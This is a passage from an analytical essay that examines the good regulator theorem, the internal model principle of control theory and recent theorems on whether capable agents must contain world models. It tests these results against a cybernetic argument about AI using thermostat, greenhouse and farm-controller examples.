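*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* gets round this by comparing whole policies. Suppose that after a certain observation, the regulator gives response r₁ with probability *q* and r₂ the rest of the time. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always gave r₁ after that observation, and B the distribution if it always gave r₂. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two, and mixing can't reduce entropy below the average:

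$$H\big(qA + (1-q)B\big) \ge qH(A) + (1-q)H(B)$$

If A and B differ, the left side is strictly larger, so at least one of the two policies without a coin toss has lower entropy than the mixture. If A and B are the same, the coin toss makes no difference and the regulator can drop it. Harwood uses the same argument to show that two observations with the same P[S|X] should get the same response. His version also lets chance affect the outcome after the regulator has responded.

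Neither repair extends the theorem to new kinds of disturbance, because both still assume a fixed list of states with definite probabilities. Conant and Ashby allow those probabilities to change slowly, in which case the best mapping changes with them. But the list stays fixed, so the theorem applies only to the mildest kind of open environment. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) is inspired by Conant and Ashby's paper but describes the theorem as having little immediate use for studying neural networks, partly because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

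### "Every" good regulator

The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, although the paper's title refers to every good regulator. Conant and Ashby concede in their comments on the proof that some optimal regulators are not models, and they describe all of those as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out the mismatch with the title in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). They credit the mathematician John Baez, in a 2016 blog post, and Wentworth with noticing it earlier. According to Thobani, the proof shows that if a system has a good regulator, it has at least one whose response is a function of the state.

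The theorem also doesn't cover regulators that are very good but not optimal. Suppose a tank controller adds 100 litres instead of 200 on one in every hundred mornings when the tank starts at 100. It fails to fill the tank about once in 300 mornings, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.03 bits. The theorem doesn't apply to this controller, because an optimal one would bring the entropy to zero. It wouldn't apply to a trained AI system that makes occasional mistakes either, unless those mistakes were unavoidable.

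The restriction to simple regulators is less of a problem if we read the theorem as advice to designers. Randomness can't lower the entropy, so a designer who wants an optimal regulator can consider only those that give one response to each state. For the tank, that leaves 27 possible controllers to check, six of which are optimal. Conant and Ashby correctly draw this conclusion, but it doesn't imply that the designer should build a model before choosing among the 27.

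"Simplest" also has a narrow meaning here, namely that the response has no randomness left once the state is known. Thobani doubts that such a regulator is always the simplest to build, since removing noise from a device can take extra work. And if "simplest" meant using the fewest different responses, the simplest tank controller would add 200 litres every morning. Preferring that kind of simplicity would favour ignoring the state wherever the environment allows it.

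### What is inside the regulator

Conant and Ashby also concluded that if a regulator succeeds, either someone built a sufficiently similar model of the system it regulates, or one developed as the regulator improved. Their claim about the brain depends on this conclusion.

But the proof deals only with which responses follow which states. According to Wentworth, once the problem of imperfect sight is fixed, it can show that every simplest optimal regulator behaves like one that first works out the system's state and then chooses its response from that. The regulator need not actually work out the state. For example, a controller that adds 200 litres every morning without measuring the tank behaves exactly like one that measures the level and looks it up on a card where every line reads "add 200".

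Harwood makes the same point about his own extension of the theorem, which he calls behavioural and not structural. Conant and Ashby's definition of a model makes this limitation hard to avoid. They say it is essentially the "Black Box" definition, which by their own account ignores internal states, so a proof that uses it can't show that the brain contains a model in the sense that would interest a neuroscientist.

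A defender of step 3 can add conditions that do constrain the regulator's internal structure, as Wentworth's repaired theorem does. But the conclusion then depends mostly on those conditions, and the defender has to show that AI systems in open environments meet them.

### Steadiness without a target

The good regulator theorem can't support step 4 of the cybernetic argument, which moves from models to goals. Harwood repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a long primer on the theorem. A thermostat that holds a room at 350 °F (about 177 °C) with near certainty is a good regulator by Conant and Ashby's measure, even though the room is hot enough to bake a cake. The same is true of a controller that keeps the greenhouse at 45 °C.

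Before choosing entropy as their measure, Conant and Ashby define a set G of good outcomes and call a regulator good if it keeps the outcome in G whatever the disturbance. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, where G contains the events in which the shot hits the bird. They then mention a second possible measure, the size of the errors on a numerical scale, but use entropy for the rest of the paper. One advantage they give is that entropy also works for outcomes that can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. But entropy doesn't depend on which outcomes are good. If the only outcomes are "hit" and "miss", their entropy is the same whether the hunter hits every bird or misses every bird.

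A controller can even score better on entropy while doing worse by the owner's standards. Suppose the owner of the tank wants exactly 200 litres in it, to leave room for rain. The controller can't remove water, so it misses this target on the one morning in three when the tank starts full. At best it reaches 200 litres on the other two, which gives an entropy of about 0.92 bits. A controller that fills the tank every morning never gives the owner what she wants, but its entropy is zero, so it ranks higher on Conant and Ashby's measure.

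A reader of Harwood's 2025 post objected that narrowing the spread of outcomes, without saying where they should fall, doesn't look like regulation. Harwood replied that a narrow spread is often necessary for reaching a goal, even if it isn't enough. A thermostat that leaves a room equally likely to be at any temperature from −25 °C to 75 °C achieves a pleasant average of 25 °C, but a better one would keep the room close to 25 °C. Thobani passes on a reviewer's related suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought that confining the outcome to a narrow range was the hard part, and that where to put the range was a matter of choice.

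This is a sensible way to defend the measure, but someone outside the theorem still has to choose the target. Putting G back into the proof would give the theorem a target, but only because someone had specified the good outcomes at the start. The proof would still work, because a regulator that always keeps the outcome in G can settle on any one of the responses it uses in each state, which again makes its response a function of S.

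### Defences and a replacement

Some recent writers still find the 1970 paper useful. In *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary for a collection of foundational papers in complexity science, Crutchfield connects it with later advances in nonlinear dynamics and information theory. He sees today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of cybernetics. These links to later work are a good reason to read the paper, but they don't strengthen its proof.

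Alicea and colleagues want to use the theorem to design AI systems with world models. They take good regulation to involve a one-to-one match between the regulator's states and the system's, but Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't establish this. They also recognise that such matching has limits. One of their examples is an emergency stop while cycling, which they say a regulator can't deterministically prepare for.

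More surprisingly, given how others use the theorem, they think much behaviour that looks purposeful isn't, and they propose treating intelligence as "embodied non-purposeful good regulation". So although they are sympathetic to the theorem and want AI to have world models, they don't think regulation implies a purpose. Someone who accepts their version of step 3 would still need a separate argument for step 4.

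Virgo and colleagues replace the theorem with one that covers every good regulator. They bring back the set of good outcomes, now as a set of combinations of the agent's internal state and its environment's state. An agent is a good regulator if some non-empty collection of these good combinations is closed, meaning that an agent and environment in the collection never leave it. For each internal state, an observer can list the environment states paired with it in the collection and treat that list as the agent's beliefs about its environment. Because the collection is closed, these beliefs stay consistent as the agent acts and receives new information. If the environment's state is on the list for the agent's current internal state, its next state will be on the list for the agent's next internal state.

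The beliefs in this theorem depend on the observer, who decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, which outcomes count as good, and which closed collection to use. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's goals and beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the agent.

Virgo and colleagues also accept that some of the resulting models are trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, roughly that the door is where it should be, and that belief never changes. A detective's beliefs change with each clue and affect what the detective does next. The theorem covers both cases, so Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that the design of a regulator should always begin with a model.

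## Control without a model, and what counts as having one

Engineers built good regulators long before anyone claimed that a regulator must be a model. A room thermostat turns the heating on when the room cools to one temperature and off when it warms to a slightly higher one, without predicting anything. If such devices lack models, step 3 of the cybernetic argument is false as a general claim about control, and defenders of the argument have to explain why control in open environments would still require one.

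### Devices that only react

Kennaway argues in *Without models* that neither a thermostat nor a car's cruise control contains a model. By a model he means something whose parts relate to one another as the corresponding parts of the world do. The designer of a thermostat needs a model, if only to make the heating come on when the room is cold rather than hot. But the finished device works by its switching rule, however the designer chose it.

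Many industrial controllers use a richer rule called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. It starts from the error, which is the target minus the current reading, and adds up three terms:

- The proportional term depends on the error now, so a colder greenhouse gets more heat.
- The integral term depends on the sum of past errors, so the heat keeps rising for as long as the greenhouse stays too cold.
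- The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing, so the heat eases off when the temperature is already climbing quickly.

An engineer or an automatic procedure chooses the weight of each term. Kennaway cites a commercial precision temperature controller that works this way and senses only the temperature. The automatic tuning methods he found inject test signals and adjust the weights until performance improves. He counts this as control without a model, which is fair, although the weights end up depending on how the equipment responds to heat.

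Philosophers have argued more about a mechanical example, James Watt's centrifugal governor for steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that thinking might not involve internal representations. The angle of the arms varies with the engine's speed, but he held that calling the angle a representation of the speed explains nothing, because the angle and the speed continuously change each other. William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed. Even if he is right, the angle gives only the current speed, and nobody could use it alone to predict what would happen if the valve moved.

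From the 1980s, Rodney Brooks built mobile robots out of layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, which linked sensors to motors without a central map. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined even simpler vehicles, with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each wheel. If each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, the vehicle turns towards a lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. If each drives the motor on its own side, the vehicle turns away. Onlookers easily see attraction or fear in this, though only two wires connect the sensors to the motors. Virgo and colleagues count Braitenberg's vehicles among the systems that seem to contradict Conant and Ashby.

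### What a thermostat senses

In Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof, the regulator can respond to the state of its surroundings, S. In the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Kennaway objected that a thermostat measures only the outcome, Z, which is the temperature of the room, and has no information about S, such as the wind or sunshine that changes that temperature. The theorem's diagram has an arrow from S to the response, R, whereas a diagram of a thermostat would have an arrow from Z back to R, which makes a loop. Kennaway concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to any control system that senses the variable it controls.

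Harwood replied that the loop disappears if we unroll it in time. The temperature at one moment affects the heater at the next, which affects the temperature after that, and so on. Kennaway objected that even in the unrolled diagram, the heater responds to earlier temperatures and not to S. He also thought that a room thermostat works in continuous time, and that an endless chain of identical steps is still a loop. Another commenter answered that the heater takes a while to affect the sensor, so any time step much shorter than this delay would describe the system equally well.

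The length of the steps matters less than what can be learned from the reading. Suppose the greenhouse is 2 degrees too cold while the heater is adding 4 degrees. Anyone who knew both figures could work out that the weather is taking away 6. But that figure describes the last hour's weather, and it helps in choosing the next hour's setting only if the cold tends to last. Wentworth's version of the theorem for regulators with imperfect observations can cover a single step of the unrolled loop. But it requires an optimal regulator, and a thermostat that lets the temperature drift between two switching points usually isn't one.

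Conant and Ashby had considered this kind of control. They wrote that a regulator that responds to errors receives information about the disturbance, but only after it has passed through the system. Such regulation can't be perfect, they argued, because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. Their example is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Part of its brain generates more heat if the blood cools, but the blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. They called control by errors "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and thought that higher animals kept it mainly in reserve.

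Sensing errors can make a model unnecessary, an advantage that Conant and Ashby passed over. One commenter suggested heating a house using only outdoor measurements and a good model of how heat gets in and out. Kennaway replied that the model would have to include the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater, the people and pets inside, the temperature of adjoining rooms and anything else the designer had overlooked. An indoor thermometer registers the combined effect of all of these.

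This is a problem for the cybernetic argument, because a controller can then deal with disturbances that nobody listed. If a pane of greenhouse glass cracks in a way no designer foresaw, the temperature drops and the heater comes on. But this works only if the error shows up before the damage is permanent, and if the same response corrects it whatever the cause. Neither condition holds for whitefly, because by the time the tomatoes wilt it may be too late, and more heat won't help.

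### Cancelling a constant disturbance

Control theory has its own result linking regulation with models, called the internal model principle. The simplest case involves a constant disturbance. Suppose a cold spell would leave the greenhouse 6 degrees below its target. Each hour, the controller reads the shortfall and sets the heating for the next hour. If the cold takes away *d* degrees and the heater adds *u* degrees in hour *t*, the shortfall is

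$$e_t = d - u_t$$

A proportional controller might set the next hour's heating to half the current shortfall, $u_{t+1} = \tfrac12 e_t$. An integral controller, or integrator, adds half the current shortfall to the heating already on, $u_{t+1} = u_t + \tfrac12 e_t$.

| Hour | Proportional: heating | Proportional: shortfall | Integral: heating | Integral: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
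| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 4.12 | 5.62 | 0.38 |
| Eventually | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The proportional controller never reaches the target, because it heats only while there is a shortfall. If it multiplied the shortfall by *k* instead of a half, the final shortfall would be 6/(1 + *k*) degrees. But the temperature settles only if *k* is less than 1, so the final shortfall is always more than 3 degrees. The integrator halves the shortfall every hour, so the shortfall approaches zero.

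It would do so even if the heater had lost half its power. The shortfall would then shrink by a quarter each hour instead of a half, and the heater's setting would rise to 12 instead of 6. A controller fixed at 6 would have been perfect with the original heater, but would now leave the greenhouse 3 degrees too cold.

To hold the error at zero, a controller has to keep supplying the right amount of heat while the thermometer shows no error. It therefore needs an internal state that can maintain any constant output without input. The integrator has such a state, because its rule becomes $u_{t+1} = u_t$ when the error is zero. The cold spell follows the same rule, $d_{t+1} = d_t$, so in this sense the controller contains a generator of constant disturbances.

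Other disturbances require other generators. If the cold deepened by 1 degree every hour, this integrator would lag behind and leave the greenhouse 2 degrees too cold. The controller would need a second integrator to remove that error. To cancel a smooth daily cycle exactly, it would need an oscillator with a period of 24 hours.

### The internal model principle

In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved a general version for linear systems, in which effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes. A regulator that keeps the error at zero even when the system's parameters change slightly must use feedback from the variable it regulates. It must also contain a suitably duplicated model of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and target signals. *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976)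 helped to establish the name.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, extends the idea to systems that need not be linear. He calls the source of the outside signals the exosystem, and his theorem has four conditions:

- Internal stability: from any starting point, the whole system settles into a pattern that the exosystem determines.
- Perfect regulation: the error is then zero.
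- Error feedback: the exosystem affects the controller only through the error, so while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its current one.
- Detectability: someone who watched the controller's states for long enough could work out the state of the exosystem.

Harwood's explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, gives a short version of the proof. Suppose two different states of the exosystem occurred with the same controller state. While the error is zero, the controller runs on its own, so its later states would also be the same in both cases. Nobody watching the controller could tell the two cases apart, which contradicts detectability. Each state of the exosystem must therefore have its own controller state, and the controller moves through these states in step with the exosystem.

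A reader told Harwood that the theorem seemed to be "assuming the conclusion". Harwood said that sounded about right, but added that control theorists claim the assumptions hold naturally when a controller is doing its job.

That claim is doubtful for many controllers. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) that a controller can't run on its own if it has to keep reacting to noise. A greenhouse controller may hold the temperature within a degree of its target on a gusty day, but it never stops using its thermometer. They also find that the standard result needs the assumption that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. They consider this hard to justify in practice. Without it, they can prove only that the controller models the combined system of environment, equipment and controller.

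The principle is compatible with Conant and Ashby's claim that control by errors can't be perfect. In the table above, the hourly shortfalls under the integrator add up to 12 degrees before they die away. Control becomes perfect only in the long run, and only for the kind of disturbance that the controller can generate. An engineer can build in a generator for cold spells or daily cycles, but not for a disturbance whose pattern nobody has anticipated and the controller can't learn. The principle therefore has limited implications for open environments.

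### Whether an integrator is a model

Thobani argues that the principle's definition of a model is too permissive. He imagines a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock permanently far up the beach, while a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock's steady radioactive decay serves as a clock. The height of every later wave can be worked out from the rock's position and the time, so the rock meets the formal criteria for a model of the waves, even though it makes no use of this information.

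Harwood has a similar example in *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*. Two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, each count as a model of the other. But if someone smashes the clock in Brighton, the one in Aberystwyth keeps running as before, whereas Harwood would expect an agent's world model to change when the world does. He also notes that the principle describes a controller only once it is in a good state, and doesn't cover how it gets there from a bad one.

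Thobani holds that a genuine model must make predictions that the system can use. He also discusses whether it must keep working when cut off from what it models, though he suspects that a weaker form of this requirement is enough. An integrator does better than the rock on the first requirement, because its stored value sets the heater. The two are alike on the second. The rock keeps matching the waves after they stop reaching it, and if the thermometer failed and showed zero error, the heating would stay at 6 degrees, which would be right for as long as the cold spell lasted.

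Even so, the integrator models very little. With the weakened heater, its stored value settles at 12 although the weather still takes away 6 degrees, so the value records the response needed, not the cold. The same integrator could hold a car's speed on a long hill. It doesn't predict what would happen if the vents opened, so it isn't a world model in the sense step 3 needs. Wonham himself wrote that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence" and left learning and problem-solving open.

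### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues' theorem avoids these conditions by using a different idea of a model. It treats the agent and its environment as two coupled machines that run in steps. Let *m* be the agent's internal state and *s* the state of its surroundings. Each step has three parts:

1. The agent's state determines its response, $r = \rho(m)$.
2. The surroundings change and produce an observation, $(s', x) = e(s, r)$.
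3. The agent updates its state, $m' = u(m, x)$.

An observer chooses a good set, G, of pairs (*m*, *s*). The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset C, called the regulating set, that is forward-closed, which means that whenever (*m*, *s*) is in C, the next pair (*m*′, *s*′) is too. A system that starts in C therefore stays in G forever.

The observer can now attribute a belief to each of the agent's internal states. It consists of all the states of the surroundings that C pairs with that internal state:

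$$\psi(m) = \{\, s : (m, s) \in C \,\}$$

These beliefs also have to change sensibly. Suppose someone knows that the surroundings are in one of the states in a set B, makes response *r* and then observes *x*. They can narrow down the new state to

$$\text{update}(B, r, x) = \{\, s' : e(s, r) = (s', x) \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}$$

The beliefs are consistent if the agent's next belief always includes everything that this reasoning leaves open:

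$$\text{update}(\psi(m), \rho(m), x) \subseteq \psi(u(m, x))$$

The next belief may be vaguer than the evidence allows, because Virgo and colleagues let the agent forget.

The proof is short. If *s* is in ψ(*m*), then (*m*, *s*) is in C. Because C is forward-closed, (*m*′, *s*′) is in C too, so *s*′ is in ψ(*m*′). Every state that the reasoning leaves open arises in this way, so the next belief includes them all. The argument also works in reverse, so a set is forward-closed exactly when the beliefs it defines are consistent. Since C lies within G, the agent's beliefs always imply that things are as the observer says they should be. The full theorem is that, for a given G and C, an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs of this kind.

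A simplified thermostat shows what these beliefs look like. Its only internal states are "on" and "off". At each step, the room warms by 1 °C if the heating is on and cools by 1 °C if it is off. The sensor reads "low" at 19 °C or below, which turns the heating on, and "high" at 22 °C or above, which turns it off. Any other reading leaves the heating as it is. If G is the range from 19 to 22 °C, the regulating set pairs "on" with 19, 20 and 21 °C, and "off" with 20, 21 and 22 °C.

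When the heating is on, the observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19, 20 or 21 °C. One step later, the room must be at 20, 21 or 22 °C. If the reading is then "high", the room must be at 22 °C. The heating goes off, and the observer can now say only that the thermostat believes the room is at 20, 21 or 22 °C, which is true but less precise than the evidence allowed.

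The belief depends on the observer's choices as well as on the thermostat. If the observer had chosen a good set from 10 to 30 °C and used the largest possible regulating set, the belief with the heating on would have been "somewhere from 10 to 29 °C". The two machines also have almost symmetric roles in the mathematics, so someone could call the room the agent and the thermostat its environment.

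The doorstop is at one extreme, where the only belief attributed to it is the whole regulating set. That set may be complicated, but its complexity doesn't depend on anything the doorstop does or detects, so Virgo and colleagues don't recommend taking the interpretation seriously.

The detective is at the other extreme, because the list of remaining suspects changes with the evidence and determines whom to question next. Virgo and colleagues place Braitenberg's vehicles in between, because the vehicles rely partly on their own responses and partly on how their surroundings behave. The paper doesn't offer a measure of how trivial a model is, so we can't use the theorem to determine how close a given AI system is to the detective.

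Their theorem applies to every good regulator in their sense, but only in a deterministic world that runs in discrete steps. They say that extending it to chance events is not obvious. The observer also has to describe the surroundings completely, including every disturbance that could push the system out of the regulating set. In an open environment, nobody can do that in advance.

### The kind of model that step 3 needs

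In these results, a "model" can be something that resembles the environment, holds information about it, or can be described as having beliefs about it. The internal model principle is about resemblance. For example, an integrator resembles the constant disturbance it cancels, because its output also stays constant when its input is zero. But resemblance isn't enough for control, since a clock in Aberystwyth resembles a clock in Brighton and neither helps to control the other.

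A system can carry information about something without resembling it. A commenter on Kennaway's post proposed that a controller has a model whenever it shares mutual information with its environment. By that standard a thermostat has a model of the room's temperature, and *From Maps to Metabolism* also concludes that it does. Kennaway was willing to call the bent metal strip in a thermostat a trivial model of the temperature, but he pointed out that a thermometer can contain the same strip and doesn't control anything.

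In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) measures the complexity of a record of outcomes by the length of the shortest program that could produce it, and counts a regulator as good if it makes the record simpler than it would have been without regulation. The more the regulator simplifies the record, the more the evidence favours a regulator that shares a lot of information with the world. This supports the idea that good regulators carry information about the world, but it doesn't show that they can predict the effects of actions they haven't taken.

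Being describable as having beliefs is the weakest of the three criteria, since even a doorstop meets it. Baltieri and colleagues show that any controller with an internal model in the control theorists' sense also meets it, but the beliefs attributed to such a controller follow a fixed course regardless of what it observes.

Step 3 requires the system to contain information about what would happen under different responses, and to be able to use it to choose between them. This would let the farm system work out, on the night of a power cut, whether to run the heater or the pumps. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady without any such information. Defenders of step 3 therefore have to start from a harder achievement than keeping one quantity steady, such as succeeding at many different tasks or continuing to succeed when the environment changes.

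## When a capable agent must contain a world model

Several theorems since 2021 assume an achievement of this harder kind and identify information that a system must hold to succeed. They are the best support for step 3 of the cybernetic argument, though each covers only certain kinds of openness. In the simplest case, the environment is fixed but the system doesn't know what it will have to do next.

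### A memory that must serve later tasks

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth puts a delay between observing and acting. The regulator first receives data, X, and stores part of it in a memory, M. Later data, Y, determine which task the regulator faces, and it must respond using only M and Y. Storage uses resources, so M should hold as little information as possible without making the responses worse.

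Suppose the greenhouse either has whitefly or doesn't. On Monday the farm system counts the insects on some sticky traps, which then go in the bin. On Friday the owner will ask either whether to sell the young plants to a garden centre or whether to release predatory wasps. Selling earns 1 if the plants are healthy and costs 9 in compensation if they are infested, so it pays if the chance of whitefly is below 10%. Releasing wasps costs 1 either way and saves 2 if there is whitefly, so it pays if the chance is above 50%.

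| Insects on Monday's traps | Chance of whitefly | Sell the plants? | Release wasps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Yes | No |
| A few | 30% | No | No |
| Many | 80% | No | Yes |

If the system knew on Monday that Friday's question would be about wasps, it would only have to remember whether there were many insects. Because it could be asked either question, it has to distinguish all three cases. It can forget whether the few insects were on the east or west trap, as long as that doesn't affect the chance of whitefly.

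The general proof works the same way. The regulator's Bayesian posterior is the probability of each possible state given what it has observed. Two observations with the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so a minimal memory doesn't distinguish them. Two observations with different posteriors need different memories if at least one task has a different best response for each. Wentworth calls a set of tasks "sufficiently rich" if this holds for every such pair. With a sufficiently rich set, the minimal memory corresponds one to one with the posterior. The owner's two questions are rich enough for the three cases in the table, but they wouldn't be if another trap count gave a 40% chance of whitefly, because each question has the same best answer at 30% and 40%.

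Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one constrains what the regulator stores as well as how it responds. It requires four conditions: optimal decisions, data that arrive in stages, a need to minimize storage, and a rich set of tasks. The third condition matters less than it may seem. Without it, the system could store the traps themselves, but anyone could still work out the posterior from them. The first condition is harder to meet, because a system that decides well but not optimally could fail to distinguish some of the cases.

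The memory also does not have to be a world model. In the example, it could consist of the labels A, B and C, which record how likely whitefly is but not what wasps do to whitefly. Wentworth's theorem assumes that the regulator makes optimal decisions, which already presupposes knowledge of what wasps do. The memory would have to include the effects of actions only if the regulator was uncertain about them, such as whether this year's whitefly can survive the spray.

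### Reading probabilities off choices

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues is directly about the effects of actions. In their environment, taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability, P. A policy for a single goal reveals little about these probabilities, only about 14 bits in Harwood, Faustino and Altair's calculation for nine states and three actions. Richens and colleagues show that a policy for many goals can reveal nearly everything about them.

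Their goal-conditioned agents take each goal as an input. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of such sub-goals it puts in order. "Fill the tank, then open the valve, then return to the yard" has depth 3. Goals can also offer alternatives, in which case the longest alternative sets the depth. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*,

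$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{success of the best possible policy})$$

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the farm has an old generator that starts on 70% of attempts. A tester asks the farm system to switch on either a green or a red lamp, then try the generator ten times. The system succeeds with green only if the generator starts at most *k* times, and with red only if it starts more than *k* times.

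| *k* | Chance of at most *k* starts | Chance of more than *k* starts | Better lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

An optimal system changes from red to green at *k* = 7. The tester divides 7 by the ten attempts and gets 0.7, without watching the generator. The tester can reconstruct the whole table of transition probabilities by posing similar goals for every state, action and outcome.

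A system with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse lamp if that lamp's chance of success is at least half the other's. It can therefore choose green at *k* = 6 or red at *k* = 7, but not green at 5 or red at 8. The switch from red to green must come at 6, 7 or 8, so the system's mistakes make the tester's estimate less precise but still keep it between 0.6 and 0.8.

### How accurate the model must be

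The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let X be the number of successes in N attempts, and let *k*\* be the lowest value of *k* at which the agent commits itself to "at most *k*". Its choices at *k*\* and just below it imply that

$$P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

So *k*\* can't lie far out in either tail of the distribution. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance that X is at least *t* standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + *t*²), and the same goes for the other side. Combining the two gives *t*² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), and N attempts make a goal of depth *n* = 2N + 1, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first action takes one. Dividing by N, Richens and colleagues get

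$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P̂ is the tester's estimate.

If an outcome has a probability of 0.5 and the agent never does worse than the best policy, a depth of 51 guarantees an error of at most 0.1. The same accuracy requires a depth of 101 if the failure rate is 0.5, and 501 if it is 0.9. An agent that fails most of the time must therefore still know its environment well, provided it maintains that success rate, relative to the best policy, on very long goals.

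Rare events are an exception, and they cause much of the trouble on a real farm. If the generator catches fire on 2% of starts, the error bound for an optimal agent at depth 51 is about 0.028, which exceeds the probability itself. The agent could therefore act as if fires never happen.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then estimated every transition probability from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error for some of the training amounts and depths.

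| Greatest goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More training helped at every depth. Deeper goals helped the well-trained agents most, presumably because the others had little more knowledge to reveal. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked because they did well on average.

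The test was limited to agents that had learned an explicit model from their training steps and planned with it. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that is known to be there. The experiment doesn't show that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one. Other researchers have studied that question by looking inside trained networks.

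### Agents that look one step ahead

For goals of depth 1, a tester learns nothing from the bound. Richens and colleagues proved that a myopic agent, one competent only at goals to be met by its very next action, doesn't need a world model even if it is optimal, so this limit is not a weakness of their method.

Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result. If the goal is to have the greenhouse above 18 °C at the next step, it must know that the heater is a better choice than the vents. It doesn't need to know whether their chances of success are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%.

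Richens and colleagues prove that a myopic agent's choices give no bound on transition probabilities by considering an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probability of each outcome, so the agent's choices are compatible with every probability from 0 to 1 for any one transition.

This matters for step 3, because a myopic agent can be very versatile. With 20 states, more than a million different sets of states could be the target for the next step, and an optimal myopic agent handles all of them. An agent can therefore handle a wide range of goals without containing a world model, unless the goals also extend over several steps, as most goals on a farm do. The result is also relevant to proposals to make AI safer by keeping it short-sighted.

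### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the green and red lamps would pick the better lamp half the time, so it would do at least half as well as the best policy. Yet we could learn nothing about the generator from its choices.

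Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original theorem assumes competence at goals such as "at most five starts in ten attempts", which covers 638 different sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes needs only goals with two sequences each, such as "the generator starts at the first attempt, or it fails *s* times in a row". For a worse generator that starts one time in five, an optimal agent prefers the run of failures up to *s* = 7, when that run has a 0.21 chance. It prefers the single start from *s* = 8, when the run's chance falls to 0.17. This switch places the generator's probability of starting between 0.188 and 0.203.

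The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if the agent's observations are completely uninformative. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. A blindfolded agent could stumble around the farm until it happened to try the generator ten times, and it would achieve the goal without knowing it. Only its first choice, between the lamps, requires any knowledge. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and that it might fail if slow success counted for less. Most real tasks have deadlines, so this extension supports step 3 less strongly than its title suggests.

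*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes a more practical approach, using bets about future observations. For example, the farm system might have to bet on whether the soil sensor will read "wet" after the pump has run for an hour, and it succeeds if it bets correctly. Nayebi assumes only that the system does well on average, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem sets a limit for every goal.

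An average can still be informative, because wrong bets reduce the success rate more when the outcome is fairly certain. If the sensor will read "wet" with probability 0.8, the best policy succeeds 80% of the time. A system that bets the wrong way one time in ten succeeds 74% of the time, a relative shortfall of 7.5%. If the probability is 0.51, even a system that always bets the wrong way falls short by only about 4%. Low average regret therefore shows that a system usually identifies the more likely outcome when one is much more likely than the other, but shows little about cases where the two are almost equally likely.

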